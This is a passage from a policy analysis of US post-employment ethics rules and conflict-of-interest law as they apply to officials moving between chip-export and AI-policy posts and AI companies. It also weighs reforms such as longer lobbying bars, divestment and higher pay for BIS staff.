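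| Two years | People who had authority over such a matter in their last year | Represent anyone in that matter, even if they never worked on it themselves |
| One year | Senior officials | Ask their former agency for any official action on someone's behalf |
| Two years | The vice president, cabinet secretaries and the highest-ranking White House aides | Ask the same of their former agency, or of top officials anywhere in the executive branch |

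Whether an official counts as senior usually depends on pay. The threshold is 86.5 percent of level II on the pay scale for top officials, or $197,220 at the rates in OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026). Some White House aides count as senior because of their type of appointment.

The one-year bar covers more of the government for some people than for others. The White House and its offices count as a single agency, so the bar also keeps a former NSC aide from lobbying OSTP. *Appendix B to Part 2641* of the Code of Federal Regulations lists BIS as separate from the rest of the Commerce Department. Most senior BIS staff may therefore lobby other parts of Commerce as soon as they leave, though the under secretary who runs the bureau may not.

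Both bars on senior officials have exceptions for employees who represent their university and for unpaid statements based on special knowledge. Former officials may also pass on scientific or technical information under procedures their agency accepts. A tester who left CAISI for Anthropic could use that last exception to explain to former colleagues how a new model behaves.

### Why the permanent bar misses the chip controls

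The permanent bar covers matters that involve specific parties, such as a licence application, a contract or a lawsuit, but not a rule for a whole industry. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Permanent restriction on any former employee's representations to United States* gives the example of a Food and Drug Administration employee who drafts a rule for makers of a medical device. Only three or four companies make or are developing the device, but others could enter the market, so the rule counts as general. After she leaves the agency, the employee may represent one of those companies in dealing with the government over that rule.

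By the same reasoning, someone who drafted the October 2022 chip rule could later lobby BIS about it for Nvidia, one of the few companies whose chips it covered, or for Anthropic. A senior official would have to wait a year before approaching their former agency.

It makes sense to treat the two kinds of work differently. An official who handled one company's case may know its secrets and should not change sides in the same dispute. Writing a general rule mostly gives an official expertise, and few specialists would enter government if they could never afterward discuss their subject with officials on an employer's behalf. But the distinction makes less sense for AI chips than for most goods, because a general rule can cost or earn a single company billions of dollars.

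Some decisions about AI involve named companies. A chip licence does, and a decision to put a firm on the Entity List probably does too. The June 2026 order restricting Anthropic's models was a letter to the company. If Thomas Lind worked substantially on that order at the Office of the National Cyber Director, he can never represent OpenAI before the government in the same matter. A lawsuit against a general rule also has specific parties, so an official who helped defend the November 2026 chip rule in court could not later represent the suing company in that case.

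### Advice, articles and Congress

Former officials may do a great deal for an employer without contacting the government themselves. In another example from the Code of Federal Regulations, a woman who managed a research contract goes to work for the contractor. The company wants more money and a favourable end to a dispute over the contract, so she writes it a paper naming the people to approach at her old agency and explaining what to tell them. Her paper is legal, even though the permanent bar would stop her from making the same points to the agency herself.

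She would break the law if she intended the agency to know that the arguments were hers. She also could not sit prominently beside the company's negotiators, since her presence alone might influence her former subordinates. But she could publish an article supporting the company's position or speak at a large public conference, even with officials in the audience.

The executive-branch bars do not cover lobbying Congress. A former official may ask a senator to oppose a case she worked on. But she may not argue her current employer's side at a meeting to which the senator's staff have also invited someone from her old agency.

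Congress has banned private advice in two areas. For a year after leaving government, people who took part in certain trade or treaty negotiations may not use confidential information from those talks to advise anyone about them, and senior officials may not help a foreign government influence American decisions. The ban on negotiators probably does not cover Tarun Chhabra's talks with the Netherlands and Japan about chipmaking equipment, because it applies only to treaties that need the Senate's consent and trade agreements under a 1988 law. The ban on helping foreign governments does not extend to foreign companies such as ASML.

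### Shares and job offers while in office

Section 208 of the same title covers people who are still in government. They may not work on a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of their spouse, their outside employer or a company with which they are negotiating for a job. An official with a conflict can sell the asset that causes it, stay out of the matter or ask for a waiver. The agency may grant a waiver if it decides that the interest is too small to affect the official's integrity. David Sacks received his waivers on this basis.

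Section 208 reaches further than the permanent bar because it also covers matters that do not involve specific parties. Agencies have not always accepted that it covers rules. One agency apparently told the Department of Justice that section 208 might apply to a rule only if the rule affected a few private parties "immediately" and "uniquely". Current ethics rules cover decisions focused on an identifiable industry, which would include chip controls.

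The Office of Government Ethics has used a similar case in training. A trade official owns shares in General Motors and works on a dispute over China's limits on rare earth exports, which would affect carmakers and many other industries. Whether he has a conflict of interest depends partly on whether the dispute concerns identifiable industries or the economy as a whole.

Section 208 requires a direct effect, so it is easier to apply to an official who wants a job at Nvidia than to one who wants a job at Anthropic. A ban on selling chips to China immediately reduces Nvidia's sales, but an official could argue that Anthropic's gain from the ban is too indirect to count. That argument would not have worked for the AI diffusion rule, which restricted model developers directly.

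Officials must also recuse themselves while they are looking for work, even before negotiations begin. The rules are again looser for general policy. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an official inspecting a textile company must stop if she has sent it an unsolicited résumé, but an official writing a rule for an industry may continue until a company in it responds with interest. A BIS official who wrote to Nvidia about a job would have to stop working on its licence applications at once, but could keep drafting chip controls until Nvidia showed interest.

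Officials can step back from a matter without formally announcing it. The Office of Government Ethics (2016) explained that an employee who applies for a job at the University of Maryland needs to act only if her agency gives her work that affects the university. But senior officials who file public financial reports must notify their ethics office within three business days of starting to negotiate for a job. If Chhabra filed such a notice, it could show whether he was already talking to Anthropic when the White House was finishing the diffusion rule.

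A separate impartiality rule normally keeps people who come from industry out of cases involving a former employer for a year. The period is two years if the employer gave them an extraordinary payment of more than $10,000 before they joined the government. But according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), an official who received such a payment from a coal company may still help draft legislation that applies to all coal mines. A former Nvidia manager with no remaining financial interest in the company could likewise help rewrite the chip controls.

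### The pledges presidents add and revoke

Several presidents have made political appointees sign ethics pledges that are stricter than the law. In 2017, Trump's appointees promised not to lobby their agencies for five years after leaving. He released them from the promise as he left office in January 2021. Bill Clinton had similarly released his appointees twenty years earlier.

Biden's pledge extended the one-year bar on senior officials to two years. These officials also promised that, for the first year, they would not help others with lobbying they could not do themselves, which closed part of the gap that allowed private advice. Trump revoked the pledge on 20 January 2025, the day Biden's staff left office, and his second administration began without one. Today's limits therefore appear to be those in the statute and the Office of Government Ethics' rules.

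The pledges covered full-time political appointees. Career licensing officers never had to sign them, and neither did part-time advisers such as Sacks.

### Three officials under the current law

Chhabra testified to the Senate less than a year after leaving the NSC. The permanent bar did not apply because he was discussing general policy. As a deputy assistant to the president, he probably counted as senior and would have been barred from lobbying the White House for Anthropic until January 2026, but that restriction did not cover Congress. He therefore did not need the law's separate exception for testimony under oath.

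He could also have lobbied the Commerce Department about general policy from his first day at Anthropic, because Commerce was not his former agency. If he was working at Anthropic by March 2025, when it sent a submission to the White House, he could have drafted the submission but not signed it. Under Biden's pledge, he could not have lobbied the White House for Anthropic until January 2027, and the ban on assisting would probably have stopped him from drafting the submission too.

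A researcher whom a university lends to the White House under an IPA assignment becomes subject to the permanent bar like any other official. Whether the one-year bar also applies depends on total pay and on the grade of the federal post, any direct federal payment or the amount the government reimburses. At 2026 rates, a researcher who received $192,220 from a university and a $25,000 federal supplement would be covered because the total exceeds $197,220, but would not be covered without the supplement.

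During the assignment, section 208 treats the university's financial interests as the researcher's own. Ben Buchanan could not have worked on a grant that would benefit Georgetown, but chip controls had no obvious effect on the university's finances. Section 208 does not cover an employer's donors, so neither Open Philanthropy's support for CSET nor the stake that Open Philanthropy's main donor held in Anthropic created a conflict under it. After the assignment, Buchanan could legally advise Anthropic, publish articles and give interviews. If the one-year bar covered him, it would have stopped him from lobbying the White House for Anthropic, but not for Johns Hopkins, his new university.

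A licensing officer who leaves BIS for Nvidia faces a stricter permanent bar than either of them, because her work involved named companies. The Department of the Interior lists licences and permits among the matters that a lifetime ban covers. Suppose she reviewed Nvidia's application to sell H200 chips to a Chinese company. She could never represent Nvidia in that matter. A later request to sell more chips to the same buyer would probably count as the same matter, but an application for a different buyer probably would not. Deliberately leaving an application unanswered can also count as working on it.

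The other bars would hardly affect her. An officer with no staff to supervise does not have "official responsibility" for her own assignments, so the two-year bar applies to her manager instead. The one-year bar does not cover her because the ordinary federal pay scale stops at $197,200, $20 below the threshold. Although she has the most power of the three to favour a particular company, she could start at Nvidia the day after she left BIS, immediately contact her former colleagues about new applications, and explain to Nvidia how they assess the old ones.

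### The loss of specialists at BIS

Stricter rules could discourage specialists from entering government, and an agency that has lost staff, as BIS has, may need them. BIS employed 101 fewer people in April 2026 than in 2024, a fall of 19 percent, according to federal personnel figures in *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation reprinted by Transport Topics. Nearly a fifth of the 218 people in the unit that writes rules and handles licences had left, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for chip licences. The Wire China gave a higher figure, at least 30 percent, which may have covered different jobs.

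The bureau lost much of its experience when they left. Ten of the unit's 12 most senior posts changed hands after the start of 2025, and nine of the officials who left had worked at the bureau for at least a decade. An office that the Biden administration had set up to coordinate export controls with allies had no staff.

Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that applications took an average of 62 days to process in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. She said BIS processed 30,500 applications in 2025, a fifth below its average from 2019 to 2023. Chip companies complained to the Commerce Department that billions of dollars in exports, some to American allies, had been delayed.

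The departures were only one cause of the fall in processed licences, which some sources put at about 25 percent. Another person, who was familiar with the bureau, told Bloomberg that applications had fallen by 15 percent and that a government shutdown had lasted 43 days. If both percentages are right, lower demand could explain more than half of the fall. Many people also blamed Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, for insisting on the power to review nearly every licence, but the person familiar with the bureau denied that tighter control had caused a backlog.

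Some of these people lost their jobs in cuts, while others resigned or were pressured to leave. Ethics rules do not appear to have driven them out. The Office of Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) blamed the administration's "baseless distrust and marginalization of career staff". The person who defended the bureau called many of them disgruntled workers who would not change how they did their jobs.

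The losses therefore show the harm caused by a lack of specialists, but not how many specialists a stricter ethics law would deter from government work. A new restriction could also prompt more of the remaining staff to leave before it took effect. Congress could reduce that risk by applying the restriction only to new hires.

### Longer waits and limits on advice

Doubling the one-year bar would have changed little for Chhabra, who had few allies left in the White House and could still speak to Congress. It might have mattered more for Dean Ball, who joined OpenAI about eleven months after leaving OSTP. If he counted as senior, his one-year bar expired about a month after he started, while a two-year bar would have stopped him from lobbying his former boss, Michael Kratsios, for OpenAI until August 2027. Lind's contacts were more recent, so an extra year would probably have hurt OpenAI more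 in his case.

This change would make recruiting only slightly harder. Senior officials could still take any job, advise their employers and lobby other agencies. The statute already lets the Office of Government Ethics exempt certain posts if the one-year bar makes them too hard to fill and the exemption would not allow undue influence. Congress could keep that power if it lengthened the bar.

Licensing officers would need a different rule, because they earn too little to be covered by the existing bar, even if it were lengthened. One model is the law that makes some bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they have examined. A similar law could stop BIS officers from joining companies whose applications they had recently handled, and CAISI testers from joining companies whose models they had tested. It would weaken the incentive that Tabakovic and Wollmann found among patent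 examiners. If it covered the testing centre's director, it would also have made Elizabeth Kelly wait before joining Anthropic.

A temporary ban on jobs would hurt recruitment at BIS and CAISI more than a ban on lobbying would. Nvidia sells so many AI chips that almost every chip specialist at BIS would probably have handled its applications, and CAISI's testers have few leading AI developers to join. The government could pay people while they wait. Paying 15 departing officers $150,000 each for a year would cost $2.25 million, which is small compared with the value of the exports they help to supervise. But some engineers would still refuse a post if they had to spend a year away from their field afterward.

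A ban on unregistered advice would affect more people. Lobbyists have to register only if they contact officials and spend enough of their time lobbying, so a former official who coaches colleagues in private usually doesn't have to register. During their first year out of office, a ban modelled on Biden's pledge would have stopped Chhabra, and Buchanan if he counted as senior, from helping Anthropic lobby the White House, but not Commerce or Congress, because they were allowed to approach those institutions themselves.

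A broader ban, covering all advice about policies an official had worked on, would remove much of the advantage a company gains by hiring that person. It would be hard to enforce, since the advice may be just a conversation in an office. It would also badly hurt recruitment at BIS, because advising exporters on how to follow the rules is one of the main private careers open to its staff. Many would have little reason to learn the rules so thoroughly if they could not use that knowledge elsewhere.

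Disclosure would be much less restrictive. Companies could publish the names of former officials who advise them on policy, with the subject and dates of the work. NPR's listeners could then have learned whether Buchanan was still advising Anthropic in November 2026, and he would have remained free to do so.

### Limits on appointments, sale of shares and better pay

The Revolving Door Project wants a future Democratic administration to refuse people from AI companies senior posts, especially in AI policy and procurement. Its list of former Biden officials at Anthropic includes Benjamin Della Rocca and Kristine Lee, who, like Chhabra, worked at the NSC. None of the three could expect to return to a senior AI post under this policy. Officials considering jobs at AI companies would have to weigh the salary against their future in government.

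The policy would not have changed the 2022 chip controls, whose main designers came from research institutes and public service. A Republican administration that adopted the same policy could not have appointed Kratsios, who came from Scale AI, or chosen Collin Burns to run CAISI. It could have appointed Sriram Krishnan only if the ban did not cover investment firms.

Such a ban would harm CAISI most, because few people outside the leading companies have worked on the most advanced models. It would also treat a researcher who had sold all his shares the same as an executive who had kept them. A narrower rule could require people from AI companies to stay out of a former employer's individual cases, and out of general policies that mainly affect it, for a year or two. That would close the gap in the coal-mining example. A testing centre could still employ Anthropic's former researchers, but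 they could not help decide how strict its tests for every developer should be.

A requirement to sell equity would have affected Sacks more than anyone else in AI policy. If the law had barred waivers for technology investments, he would have had to sell his remaining stakes or turn down the job. He had accepted it only on condition that he could stay at Craft Ventures, so he might well have refused. Some would see his refusal as a loss of expertise, and others as a sign that the rule worked. Chhabra and Buchanan had no reported AI investments while in office, so the requirement would not have affected them.

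Shares in private companies are harder to sell because there may be no ready buyer. Full-time officials can get a certificate that lets them postpone capital gains tax when ethics rules require a sale, but special government employees such as Sacks cannot. Extending the certificates to them would make a strict rule easier to accept. Most BIS staff would lose little from a duty to sell, since section 208 already bars them from taking part in decisions that affect their investments.

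Better pay would help recruitment. The government can already pay more for posts it considers critical. According to ModernAction's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026), OPM set the usual maximum in August 2026 at level I of the top pay scale, and its director can approve higher rates. Level I is $253,100 a year. Pay at that level could help the government attract a chip engineer or a director for CAISI, though leading AI companies can pay far more.

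A pay rise might persuade a licensing officer to stay at BIS instead of joining Nvidia. Adding $50,000 to the annual salary for each of the 218 positions in the BIS licensing and rulemaking unit would cost $10.9 million a year before benefits. Congress increased the bureau's budget by 23 percent for 2026, but most of the new money was for enforcement staff, not the people who write rules and review licences. Higher pay would probably not have kept Chhabra in government, because he lost his post when the administration changed, and it would not have kept the experienced officials whom the administration pushed out.
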